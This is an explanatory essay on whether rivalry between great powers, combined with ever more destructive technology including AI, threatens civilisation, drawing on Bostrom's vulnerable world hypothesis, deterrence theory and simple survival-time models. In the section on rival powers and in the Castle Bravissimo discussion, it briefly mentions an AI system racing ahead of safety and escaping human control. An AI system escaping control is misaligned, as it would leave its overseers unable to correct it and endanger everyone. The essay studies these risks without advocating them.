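# Great-power conflict, destructive technology and existential risk from AI

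## What the argument says and the terms it uses

Great powers are states with worldwide interests and the military strength to defend them against their rivals. The usual examples today are the United States, China and Russia, and some analysts add India. Conflict between such states ranges from arms races and trade restrictions to open war. Since nuclear weapons arrived at the end of the Second World War, scientists, strategists and philosophers have disagreed over whether a world of rival states can live indefinitely with weapons that powerful. Progress in artificial intelligence has renewed the disagreement, because AI may give these rivals, and many smaller groups, new means of destruction.

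In its simplest form, the pessimistic argument is that catastrophic risk is the product of how far the world's actors are at odds with one another and how much damage each can do. Tribes armed with spears could not end civilisation however much they hated each other, and countries with hydrogen bombs but no serious quarrels would have little reason to use them. The risk is high when both factors are high, and technology keeps increasing the damage actors can do while nothing reliably reduces the conflict between them.

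For the technological half of the argument, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) writes in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that as human powers expand, so does the scale of their possible consequences, intended or not. His later "vulnerable world" hypothesis develops this point much further. For the political half, the political scientist Daniel Deudney, in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, compares the planet to a village that technology has made small and crowded. Peoples could manage without a common government when they lived far apart, but not as neighbours who keep howitzers in the back yard.

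The multiplication is only an illustration, since nobody has units for either quantity. It also leaves out a possible link between the two. Very powerful weapons might make rivals more careful and so less likely to fight. The main reply to the argument depends on that link.

### Rival powers and many hands

The argument has two branches, and evidence about one is often no evidence about the other.

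One branch of the argument concerns rivalry between great powers. These few, very well-armed states might fight each other, or fear of fighting might lead them to build things that go wrong. Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report*, written for philanthropists, groups the effects of this competition under war, accidents and the spread of dangerous technologies. Founders Pledge is unsure how large these effects are and whether some of them raise or lower the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a state racing to build AI far more capable than humans could lose the race, provoke a war that turns nuclear, or build a system that escapes human control.

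The other branch concerns the spread of destructive tools to many actors, and it does not depend on rivalry between states. Deudney's list of possible users includes cults, criminal gangs, revolutionary movements and coup plotters. If each of *n* actors independently has a probability *p* of using a weapon in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a thousand, that chance is just under 1 per cent a year with nine actors and 63 per cent with a thousand. Real actors are neither independent nor alike, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why the number of actors matters even when nearly all of them are harmless.

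In *The Precipice Revisited*, the philosopher Toby Ord applies the same reasoning to engineered diseases. Very few people want to release one, but the more people who are able to, the higher the chance that one of them would. Ord expected language models to give more people this ability unless developers removed the relevant capabilities from the models.

The branches are connected. States build most of the worst weapons because of their rivals, and other actors can acquire what they build. Deudney notes that when the Soviet Union collapsed, one fear was that its warheads and bomb material would end up with other actors.

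### The reply, and the vocabulary of deterrence

The main reply is that nuclear arsenals gave rivals this sort of power decades ago, and civilisation survived. People who make this reply may mean any of three things. The first is that more destructive power changes little, because the superpowers could already destroy each other by the 1980s. The second is that the arsenals kept the peace, because each side knew that attacking would lead to its own destruction. The third is a forecast that AI will leave this mutual threat intact.

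Sufficient capacity is not reassuring on its own, because it is equally compatible with the view that the world has been in mortal danger since the 1950s and has been lucky, which is close to what Deudney believes. It can also be disputed. Ord writes that, with current arsenals, there is no known scientific pathway from all-out nuclear war to human extinction. If he is right, a technology that opened such a pathway would be a new kind of threat, and the Cold War would be a poor guide to it.

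The claim that the arsenals kept the peace is more reassuring, but it is about how states behaved in the past. It carries over to a world with advanced AI only if the forecast holds as well. It also doesn't cover groups such as a cult with no territory or cities, which offers little to retaliate against.

Most of the argument depends on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. During the Cold War, Soviet leaders could expect that if they struck New York, the United States would destroy Moscow. Such a threat is credible only if the forces behind it can survive the attack they are meant to prevent. A state whose nuclear forces could survive an attack and retaliate has a second-strike capability. A missile submarine hidden at sea provides one because it can still fire after every base on land has been destroyed. Such a state fears a disarming first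 strike, an attack that destroys its nuclear forces before it can use them.

The security dilemma helps explain why states that want peace still arm against each other. Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, describes it as the situation in which one state's steps to protect itself make others feel less safe and arm in turn. The standard example is Britain before the First World War, which needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open but could use the same navy to raid any coast, cut off any rival's trade and isolate its colonies. British ministers saw the new German fleet as a threat to Britain. Jervis judges that they were half right, but that they tended to forget that German colonies and trade were already vulnerable to the Royal Navy.

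The severity of the dilemma depends partly on the offense-defense balance, which is how hard it is to attack compared with defending, for a given level of effort on each side. The sea, for example, made Britain hard to invade and fairly easy to protect, so after the Napoleonic Wars it could watch disturbances on the Continent with some calm. Austria, with strong powers all around it, felt that it had to interfere in its neighbours' affairs. Jervis's general point is that a state can wait to see what a rival does if it is able to survive a surprise attack, but otherwise has to react to the first ambiguous sign.

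States tend to be more nervous when defence is difficult, but nuclear weapons can be an exception. When both sides have second-strike forces, neither gains by shooting first, even though defence against a large missile attack is close to hopeless. Jervis therefore lists mutual deterrence alongside easy defence as a condition that helps states cooperate.

Leaders' beliefs about their own vulnerability can matter as much as how vulnerable they actually are. Jervis recalls that American opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought the United States could safely fall behind for a while, whereas its advocates thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Russians built one first. People now make much the same arguments about AI.

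### Why great-power war counts as a risk factor

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. A war that killed everyone would qualify, and so might one whose victor imposed a permanent worldwide tyranny. Bostrom thinks one might expect survivors to rebuild even after a global thermonuclear war had completely destroyed civilisation, in which case the war would not meet the definition. He quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that the difference between a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and one that kills everybody is far greater than the difference between peace and the 99 per cent war, because only extinction rules out the rest of human history. The distinction matters here because both sides of the dispute tend to switch between claiming that a war would be the worst ever and claiming that it would be an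 existential catastrophe.

A risk factor is a condition that raises the chance of several catastrophes without being one itself. Brian Tse (2018), in *Risks from great power conflicts*, compares great-power conflict to tobacco, which kills through many diseases. Conflict could likewise lead to nuclear winter and famine, or countries could fail to coordinate over AI and each take more risks to be first.

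Tension between great powers can cause harm even without a war. *Great power conflict*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of the Soviet Union, which signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but kept developing biological weapons for decades to gain a military advantage. No army used them, but accidental releases from research facilities killed dozens of people. A milder example is China's withdrawal from climate talks with the United States in 2022 in protest over Taiwan. Great-power war is therefore a direct threat, because the fighting could itself destroy civilisation, and the prospect of it is a risk factor, because it increases other risks, such as those from pandemics and AI.

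In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the total existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six. He estimated that roughly a tenth of that risk would disappear if one knew that the great powers would not go to war with each other in that time, a reduction of one in sixty, or about 1.7 percentage points. He put the risk from nuclear war alone at about one in a thousand, according to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). On these figures, great-power war contributes about seventeen times as much existential risk as nuclear war, so most of its contribution must come through other dangers. Ord says that precision is impossible here, and the estimate of a tenth is a judgement.

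80,000 Hours estimates that the chance of war directly causing an existential catastrophe within a century is between 0.05 and 2 per cent.

80,000 Hours bases the upper end of its estimate on a statistical model that the political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted to wars since 1816. The model implies that each war has at least a one in 3,300 chance of killing everyone, so fifty wars in a century would carry a risk of about 1.5 per cent. 80,000 Hours thinks this is too high, mainly because the model has to extrapolate to a war more than a hundred times larger than the Second World War, and settles on 1 per cent. It calculates the lower end by adding up separate risks. It puts the direct existential risk from nuclear weapons at 0.01 per cent, a tenth of Ord's figure, and attributes half of that to escalation in a major conflict. It then assumes that biological weapons, AI, other future weapons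 and conventional war each contribute the same 0.005 per cent, for a total of 0.025 per cent. Finally, it doubles both ends to allow for wars that leave survivors but permanently change the course of history for the worse.

The doubling is a guess, as 80,000 Hours more or less says, and so is the assumption that five very different dangers are equally large. The range reflects this uncertainty, with a top forty times its bottom. It also leaves out the risk that Ord's figure adds through the risk factor, so the two estimates measure different things. On both estimates, the danger is too large to ignore but far from certain to come about.

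### The arsenals then and now

The number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at about 70,300 in 1986 and stood at roughly 12,187 at the start of 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' regularly updated *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). Nine states own the weapons. Russia has about 5,420 and the United States 5,042, together 86 per cent of the total. China has 620, France 370, the United Kingdom 225, India 190, Pakistan 170, Israel 90 and North Korea 60. Secrecy makes several of these estimates very uncertain.

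About 9,745 of the warheads are in military stockpiles, and the rest are retired and awaiting dismantlement. Some 2,100 are on high alert, ready to be launched at short notice.

Most of the fall in warhead numbers since 1986 happened in the 1990s. The total still declines only because the United States and Russia are dismantling old warheads, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) thinks new ones will probably soon be added faster than old ones are dismantled. The usable stockpile has begun to grow. L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* reports that the total fell by 144 in a year while the number available for use rose by 141. Arguments based on what the superpowers could have done to each other in 1986 therefore rest on an arsenal nearly six times the size of today's, although Kristensen and colleagues warn that raw counts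 from different periods are hard to compare, since modern forces are much more capable than those of the 1950s.

### Repair, reform or revolution

The debate over AI and great-power rivalry repeats an older one about nuclear weapons. Deudney sorts the positions people have taken since 1945 into three schools, by how much of the world each would change.

The repair school proposes the least change. Its members see the bomb as one more weapon in a long series. They think states should deploy it in large numbers, prepare to use it, and in time counter it with better weapons. They have little faith in arms control, which the strategist Colin Gray called "impossible when necessary, and unnecessary when possible". Deudney thinks this school has in many ways had the most influence on what nuclear states actually do.

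Reformers rely on deterrence and try to make it safer. A threat that works in theory may fail through accident, haste or a leader's bad judgement, so they add diplomacy, treaties and less threatening ways of deploying forces. They leave states as the highest authority.

The revolution school holds that states can no longer protect anyone from nuclear attack, and that political order must therefore change as drastically as the weapons did. Its members want to eliminate nuclear weapons as completely as possible. Some think this requires world government, while others fear that such a government would be a despotism nobody could check. Many scholars, however, use "the nuclear revolution" to mean the adoption of deterrence, which Deudney classifies as a moderate reform. The pessimistic argument about AI is closest to the revolution school, and the reply that deterrence kept the peace is closest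 to reform.

Revolutionary thinking dominated from 1945 to about 1960, before the superpowers had built most of their weapons. Almost all of the "one world" thinkers of this period believed that security required a world state, but they disagreed about what kind. James Burnham proposed that the United States use its brief nuclear monopoly to destroy the Soviet Union and then set up a world government. A committee in Chicago wanted a full democratic federation with a constitution. More modest federalists would have given a world body a monopoly on nuclear weapons and nothing else. Hans Morgenthau, a leading realist, considered a world state necessary but also impossible until people felt loyal to it as they did to their nations. All of them saw that a world government might become tyrannical, and none of their safeguards seemed strong enough. Later writers, such as Deudney, have mostly given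 up on a world state in favour of agreements that would bar everyone, including any international body, from holding deployed nuclear weapons.

Many of the early one-worlders also expected a nuclear war soon unless the world reorganised itself. The world did not reorganise, and there has been no nuclear war, which is the strongest evidence for the reply. Deudney answers that the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 came much closer to nuclear use than people realised at the time, and that luck was central to avoiding it. Eighty years without a nuclear war are consistent with both luck and deterrence, but they are much harder to reconcile with the belief, common in the 1940s, that a divided world had very little time left.

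## The view that a divided world cannot survive ever more destructive tools

The best-known recent version of that belief, Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), has no deadline. Bostrom compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest shades of grey. Nobody has yet pulled out a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than to especially careful or wise technology policy. Nobody can un-invent a technology, so a black ball could not go back in the urn, and for now the world's strategy is to hope that there isn't one.

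Bostrom's main illustration alters the history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction on a walk in September 1933. It later turned out that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could have persuaded few colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. A government could have closed every physics department, but some of the expelled students would have worked out the reason. Confiscating the world's glass, metal and batteries would have been even harder. In the better of his two endings, many cities are destroyed and the authorities execute people on the spot for owning forbidden materials. In the worse one, factions fight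 nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb any more.

Nuclear bombs are expensive because of the fissile material they require, not the energy they release. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) calculates that electricity with the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost about $50,000 at wholesale prices. Nobody could have known in 1933 that the material would be an obstacle.

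### The hypothesis, and whether anyone could test it

The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless civilisation has by then moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

That condition has three features. First, states have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Second, the world has limited capacity for global governance, and no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake. Third, people's motives vary widely. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls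 the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them too.

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" for the lack of a government above states. Bostrom's condition also includes states' incomplete control over the people within them. Even well-run states fail to prevent some murders, and a society can live with that failure only while murderers lack the means to kill on a large scale.

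By devastation Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. As a share of population, 15 per cent is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza. No recorded slump comes near the economic threshold, since world output fell by perhaps 15 per cent in the Great Depression. He deliberately sets the bar below extinction because he is asking what would justify drastic steps such as far stronger policing and global governance, and a disaster well short of extinction might do so. Accepting the hypothesis therefore doesn't commit someone to the view that a divided world is heading for an existential catastrophe, which Bostrom states as a separate and stronger hypothesis.

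He regards even the weaker one as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false.

One objection is that the hypothesis can never be refuted, since a century without a black ball shows only that nobody has drawn one yet. Nielsen largely concedes this, because the hypothesis concerns all possible future technologies and people will only ever explore a small part of them. Even inventing a cheap way to end the world would show only that it was possible, not that it was nearly inevitable. But Nielsen thinks that general knowledge can still make the hypothesis more or less plausible. Nuclear weapons seemed absurd to competent people shortly before they worked. Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the American armed forces and a former teacher of physics and chemistry, said as "an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off.

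Nielsen calls the opposite view the "friendly world hypothesis": roughly, that capabilities which make ruin nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely ever to appear, even if the world stays semi-anarchic. One argument for it is that if matter could easily be triggered to destroy everything, this would already have happened by chance in billions of years. Nielsen replies that chance produces only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while people who understand a subject can look for the dangerous ones deliberately. The friendly world hypothesis is no easier to test than the vulnerable world hypothesis, and in his experience many who assume it have never argued for it. The difficulty of testing is a fair objection to treating either hypothesis as a finding. It is a weaker objection to using the vulnerable world hypothesis as a reason not to take safety for granted.

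The astronomer Milan Ćirković raises a different objection in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*. He argues that invention is not a blind draw, because engineers build every technology out of others in steps they can explain. He concludes that researchers should be able to map the tree of possible technologies, mark the dangerous branches and avoid them. He compares this to the work of a car mechanic, who doesn't know every part in detail but understands the whole car well enough to find a fault.

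Bostrom partly answers this objection. He advises slowing down dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, but admits that this makes little sense if nobody can guess a ball's colour before drawing it. So he suggests imagining that the balls have textures that hint at their colour. He also imagines elastic tying some balls together, so that drawing one pulls out others, and a crowd of scuffling prospectors instead of a single hand. The crowd is the main problem for Ćirković's proposal. A map helps if everyone who can read it avoids the same places, but a government that fears its rivals may see a black ball on the map and try to reach it before they do.

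### Four ways to be vulnerable

Easy nukes are an example of what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual will very probably devastate civilisation. Both the ease and the scale of destruction matter. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotonnes, terrorism would become much worse, but most cities would probably survive. If they could instead spend the year making a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few more years. He notes that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons.

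A divided world might not survive even a tool that destroys only one city at a time, if the tool were easy to use. Hundreds of people who had never met might each destroy a city, out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity, though no one person could carry home-made bombs to hundreds of cities without getting caught.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors are able to devastate civilisation and have ordinary reasons to do it. Bostrom's example is the "safe first strike", which he constructs by changing a few facts about the Cold War.

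He considers the actual Cold War dangerous but leaves open how dangerous. One estimate he cites, based on near misses, puts the superpowers' chance of having avoided nuclear war below 50%, while the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller hold that the probability of war was always very low. He thinks two facts reduced the danger. First, bombs were hard to make, so few states have them and, as far as anyone knows, no group outside a government ever has. Second, by the mid-1960s both superpowers had a reasonably secure second-strike capability. Before then, American war plans had put much more emphasis on striking first in a crisis.

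Second-strike forces had their own problems. Keeping bombers in the air constantly was expensive and raised the risk of an accident. A large enough number of hardened missile silos protected one side but also gave it the means to disarm the other. Submarines seemed the best answer because strategists thought them practically impossible to find. Yet Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who recalled a time when the Americans could identify Soviet submarines by hull number and knew exactly where they were. If he is right, stability depended partly on the mistaken belief that submarines could stay hidden.

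Suppose submarines had always been easy to track, nuclear explosions had destroyed other warheads over a much wider area, and nobody could have detected a missile launch in time. Whichever side struck first would have come through fairly well, or at least expected to, and the other would have lost everything. Two governments that both preferred peace might still have raced to attack, each afraid that the other was about to.

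Bostrom's main evidence about global governance also comes from the Cold War. Although both sides accepted that the danger was real, the world spent well over ten trillion dollars on nuclear arms, and decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Bostrom grants that governments might have tried harder had the risk been greater, but he calls this shaky ground on which to rest the fate of civilisation, partly because a more dangerous technology might also give states stronger reasons to cheat.

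In a Type-2b vulnerability the incentives are again ordinary, but no single actor can do much harm. Bostrom imagines a "worse global warming" in which the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so that emissions bring 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about 3, though each driver contributes only a trace. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent of annual income could tempt half the world's people into a habit, even if that many people doing it would devastate civilisation. Great-power rivalry matters less here, although a state can refuse to restrain its own polluters and leave others to suffer the damage.

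The remaining type, Type-0, is bad luck. People consult and coordinate properly before going ahead with a technology, but it has a hidden danger that they missed. In the "surprising strangelets" scenario, a particle accelerator starts a reaction that turns ordinary matter, and eventually the planet, into an exotic form called strange matter. Physicists have concluded that the chance is negligible, but Bostrom is more worried that their analysis might contain a mistake. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) suggests that the safety arguments of scientists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, would meet much stronger resistance today. It also warns against being paralysed by every new hypothesis of this kind, and argues for a credible lower bound on the probability and a survey of competing dangers before anyone gives it much weight.

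### A gamble made under rivalry

Bomb designers have made the sort of mistake that worries Bostrom. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, realised that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer ordered calculations, which indicated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 confirmed this. In 1954 the scientists behind another test, Castle Bravo, predicted a yield of 6 megatons, or at most 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. Bostrom says it was lucky that the error was in this calculation and not the one about the atmosphere. He uses the name "Castle Bravissimo" for an alternative history in which the atmosphere was flammable and the scientists missed it.

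This may not be a pure accident, even though nobody in the story wants to destroy anything. To show why, Bostrom supposes that careful work had put the chance of ignition at 1 per cent, and that ten more years of study would have settled the question. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would presumably have liked everyone to wait. But they would also have feared that Germany had an advanced bomb project and that Hitler would not stop for a 1 per cent risk of ending the world. They might have decided that testing was the smaller danger.

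The classification depends on whether the people involved would have gone ahead even if they could have coordinated. If they would have, and the test then destroys the world, they were unlucky. If they would have agreed to wait but could not trust each other to do so, the disaster is a coordination failure and belongs in the same category as the safe first strike. Nobody needs to wish to attack, because the harm is a risk imposed on everybody else. Bostrom allows that the original story could be read either way. He suggests that a race to build superintelligence could be a real case of such a failure, since the leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing to someone willing to take greater risks.

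### How the number of actors enters

The danger from easy nukes depends on how many people could use them. If *N* independent actors each have a yearly probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, the yearly risk is again 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, and civilisation's chance of getting through *y* years without one is (1 − *p*)ᴺʸ. Setting this chance to one half and solving for *y* gives the median survival time, by which half of such worlds would have had a catastrophe. When *p* is small, the median is very close to ln 2 / (*Np*), or about 0.69 divided by the expected number of catastrophes per year.

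If nine nuclear states each carry a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, their combined risk is 0.9 per cent a year and the median survival time is 77 years. If 10,000 small groups each carry a yearly risk of 0.01 per cent, their combined risk is 63 per cent a year and the median survival time is about eight months, even though each group is ten times safer than a state. Each group would have to be about 1,100 times safer than a state for the groups together to be no more dangerous than the states. The values of *p* are again only illustrative.

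In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), the physician John Sotos uses the same equation to explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. He suggests that they develop biotechnology, which greatly increases the number of individuals able to destroy their civilisation, and that one of them soon does so. He puts the number of such actors on Earth today at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. With two such actors, civilisation has a median survival time of at least a thousand years only if each leader's chance of ending it is at most 0.035 per cent a year.

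To guess how far the number might rise, Sotos searched a medical database for papers on genetic techniques. He found more than 1.5 million author names over eight years, of which almost 180,000 appeared on five or more papers. If some future discovery let 10,000 such people end civilisation, and each had a one in ten million chance of doing so in a given year, the median survival time would be about 700 years. There would also be a 1 per cent chance of the end within the first ten years, and Sotos argues that governments should plan around this shorter period. He also imagines hospitals in which a million people routinely engineer viruses to treat patients. To keep the risk equally low, each person's yearly chance of ending civilisation would then have to be below one in a billion, which he suspects human nature makes impossible.

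Publishing a paper on genetics requires far less ability than making a weapon that ends civilisation, and Sotos admits that far fewer people engineer organisms than publish on genetics. The technique in his example also doesn't exist. His conclusion that humanity's median survival time is decades to centuries is therefore only as reliable as his two inputs, one of which, *p*, nobody has measured.

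The formula suggests that removing half of the would-be destroyers would roughly halve a small yearly risk. Bostrom expects a much smaller benefit, perhaps a 5 or 10 per cent reduction in Type-1 risk, because nobody knows how destructive the next tool will be. It might allow one person to kill a million people, a hundred million or everyone, and he treats these orders of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers then saves civilisation only if the number of attackers it can withstand lies between the old figure and the new one. The range from a million deaths to everyone alive spans nearly four orders of magnitude, and a halving covers about 0.3 of one, or some 8 per cent of the range.

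Ćirković objects to treating the residual as a fixed group, because its members become destructive through what happens to them. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of them, so heavy surveillance could create more of the people the police are looking for. His example is Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is weak evidence about real people, and Aum Shinrikyo developed in democratic Japan, but *p* probably depends on politics to some extent.

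### When everyone means well

The same equation applies to people who intend no harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take some step alone, and each wants to take it only if it would benefit everyone. Each member estimates the step's value with some random error. If the step is harmful, a larger group is more likely to include someone who overestimates its value enough to take it. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, by analogy with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the goods were worth.

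In their numerical example, the step has a true value of −1, and errors in estimating it are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A single person wrongly judges the step to be worthwhile about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one person does so is about 50 per cent with four people and 58 per cent with five. Here *p* measures honest error, not malice.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and all four kept it secret. Then the staff of an American magazine, *The Progressive*, worked it out and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was contributing to the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues also imagine twenty countries that can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth judges that the benefits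 outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, which lowers the temperature for everyone.

The proposed remedy is for each member to become more reluctant to act as the group grows. In one version of the model, the best policy is to act only if the estimated benefit exceeds 0.54 when there are two people, and 1 when there are four. Members can also share their evidence, take a vote or defer to existing laws. All of this is harder in a divided world, where rivals hide their evidence from each other. Where no international law exists, obeying national law leaves the same problem between countries, since the country that judges the step most favourably will permit it. The curse also works in reverse, because a treaty that needs every signature fails if a single government misjudges it. A large number of independent actors therefore also makes it harder to reach agreements to restrain a technology.

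One objection is that lone dissenters have often been right, and the essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends them in its title. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with the same access would presumably have voted against leaking them. They reply that people may remember the successes of mavericks better than their failures. They add that the curse may have usefully offset too much deference to authority in the past, but that scientists now receive prizes for independence. Most past mavericks also did things that others could later correct, so their record is a poor guide to technologies where one mistake could be irreversible.

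### Where the model breaks down

Real actors influence one another, so their attacks may cluster. If one attack is enough for a catastrophe, clustering lowers the risk for a given *p*. When *p* is 0.1 per cent a year, nine states acting independently carry a yearly risk of about 0.9 per cent, while nine that would all attack in the same rare crisis, and never otherwise, carry a risk of 0.1 per cent. If a catastrophe takes hundreds of attacks, clustering raises the risk, because many attacks may happen at once. Imitation also raises *p* itself. Bostrom expects that after the first home-made nuclear attack, many more people would think of doing the same.

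Sotos calls his results a best case, arguing that letting *p* vary around its average can only shorten survival. This is correct if the actors differ from each other in known ways, since a few dangerous ones do more harm than many safe ones can offset, but wrong if the uncertainty is about a level of risk that they all share. For example, if the yearly risk is equally likely to be zero or 1.8 per cent, the average is still 0.9 per cent, but the chance of surviving 77 years rises from 50 to about 62 per cent.

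Counting the actors is hard even when they are states. Sotos counts only two nuclear actors because he thinks only the American and Russian arsenals could end civilisation. With *p* at 0.1 per cent, this count lengthens the median from 77 years to almost 350. But a state can contain more than one person able to launch an attack, which would raise the count. Bostrom cites Daniel Ellsberg's claim that for much of the Cold War, American authority to launch nuclear weapons extended several levels down the chain of command. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, the plotters held all three of the briefcases used to order a nuclear attack.

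A more serious weakness is that the model holds *p* constant regardless of the consequences for the attacker. For states, fear of retaliation may lower *p* as potential damage rises. This depends on the technology, however. In a safe first strike scenario, where only the side that attacks first survives, the same fear of destruction pushes leaders towards attacking. The threat of retaliation does much less to restrain the apocalyptic residual, who Bostrom thinks would not be deterred even if they were certain to be caught.

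The model also assumes that the first attack ends civilisation, but real attacks have limits. With 10,000 groups, the chance of at least one attack in a year is 63 per cent, and the expected number is one a year. If each attack destroyed a single city, the century would be terrible, but it would take a very long time to reach Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of humanity, about 1.2 billion people. Sotos mentions an earlier model by J. Cooper in which each biological attack kills about half of the population. It would take 22 such attacks, with no births in between, to reduce ten billion people to fewer than 4,000, which is Cooper's definition of extinction. The example with 10,000 groups therefore supports pessimism only if the groups have something like the pathogen that kills billions from one release.

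Defences improve along with destructive tools. Nielsen points out that the danger of a tool depends on its surroundings. Fire is less dangerous where there are fire engines and fire-resistant materials, and whether a new germ causes a pandemic depends partly on people's existing immunity. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* (Tabarrok, 2022) argues that broad, fast technological progress can lower the risk of drawing a black ball.

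Sotos doubts that defences can keep up with biological weapons. An attacker may have a long series of possible weapons, each needing its own remedy. Influenza A alone has about 880 million variants that differ at two points in its genome, although only a small fraction would function and be new to the immune system. A remedy also helps only if someone detects the outbreak, manufactures perhaps billions of doses and distributes them before the disease takes hold. Governments could fail at any of these steps through indecision alone.

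Defences do not have to be perfect, however. A constant yearly risk, even a small one, makes a catastrophe almost certain in the end, but a falling risk may not. If the risk starts at 0.9 per cent and shrinks by a twentieth every year, the chance that the catastrophe never happens is about 83 per cent. If instead the number of dangerous actors grows by 1 per cent a year, Sotos calculates that a median survival time of 600 years drops to roughly 190. Whether the risk is rising or falling can matter more than its current level, and the model does not predict which will happen.

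### Which quantities are in dispute

Bostrom is pessimistic about small groups because he expects some future technology to make *N*, the number of people able to cause mass destruction, so large that no realistic reduction in *p* would be enough. He is pessimistic about states because he thinks a change in technology could sharply increase *p* even if no new state acquired nuclear weapons.

Some critics reply that rivals have had this kind of power since the Cold War. They mainly dispute *p* for states, which they expect deterrence to keep very low, and some also dispute how much damage new weapons would add. These arguments have little relevance to non-state groups, such as a cult with a pathogen.

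Those who worry mainly about an AI race can accept that *N* is small and that no leader wants a catastrophe. They think rivalry makes a developer more likely to cause one by accident, as in Castle Bravissimo, and that two competitors are enough to create that risk.

For states, evidence about *p* would make the most difference. With *p* at 0.1 per cent, a tenth nuclear state would shorten the median survival time only from 77 years to 69, whereas halving *p* would double it to 154. Most of the disagreement about states is therefore about how leaders behave when they are afraid. A single discovery could raise the number of small groups able to cause a catastrophe from almost none to thousands, so even a good estimate of *p* for these groups would offer little reassurance without some idea of how likely that discovery is.

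## The view that nuclear weapons already gave rivals this power

People who expect deterrence to keep *p* low for states argue that a weapon can add only so much fear. A government that expects to lose its ten largest cities if it attacks has about as much reason to hold back as one that expects to lose its hundred largest. Once rivals can threaten each other with this much damage, deadlier weapons should change their decisions very little.

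The economist Thomas Schelling (1980), in *The strategy of conflict*, measures a deterrent by how many missiles a state can expect to have left after an enemy's first strike. Suppose that twenty would be enough to punish the attacker. If the strike destroys 90 per cent of the force, the state needs 200 missiles, and any more add little. If the enemy learns to destroy 99 per cent, the state needs 2,000. A more powerful bomb barely changes these numbers, but a better way of finding and destroying launchers could leave the state with too few missiles to deter an attack. Most of the dispute about AI and deterrence is therefore about whether nuclear forces can still survive a first strike.

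If deterrence is already saturated, a deadlier weapon would do little to reduce the chance of an attack, but it could still make an attack more harmful. A pathogen able to kill everyone could hardly deter leaders more than the threat of losing every large city, but the result would be far worse if deterrence failed.

### The power to hurt

Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, separates two uses of force. A country that is strong enough relative to its opponent can take what it wants by occupying land or disarming the opponent. It can also simply hurt people by destroying what they value. Rosalind Delmar, in *The Big Fist*, her review of the book containing this essay, quotes his view that modern technology had made "pure, unconstructive, unacquisitive pain and damage" much more important to strategy. An army once had to beat the opposing army before it could do much harm to the population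 behind it. Nuclear missiles can hit cities without that victory, so a country that has lost every battle can still destroy the winner's capital.

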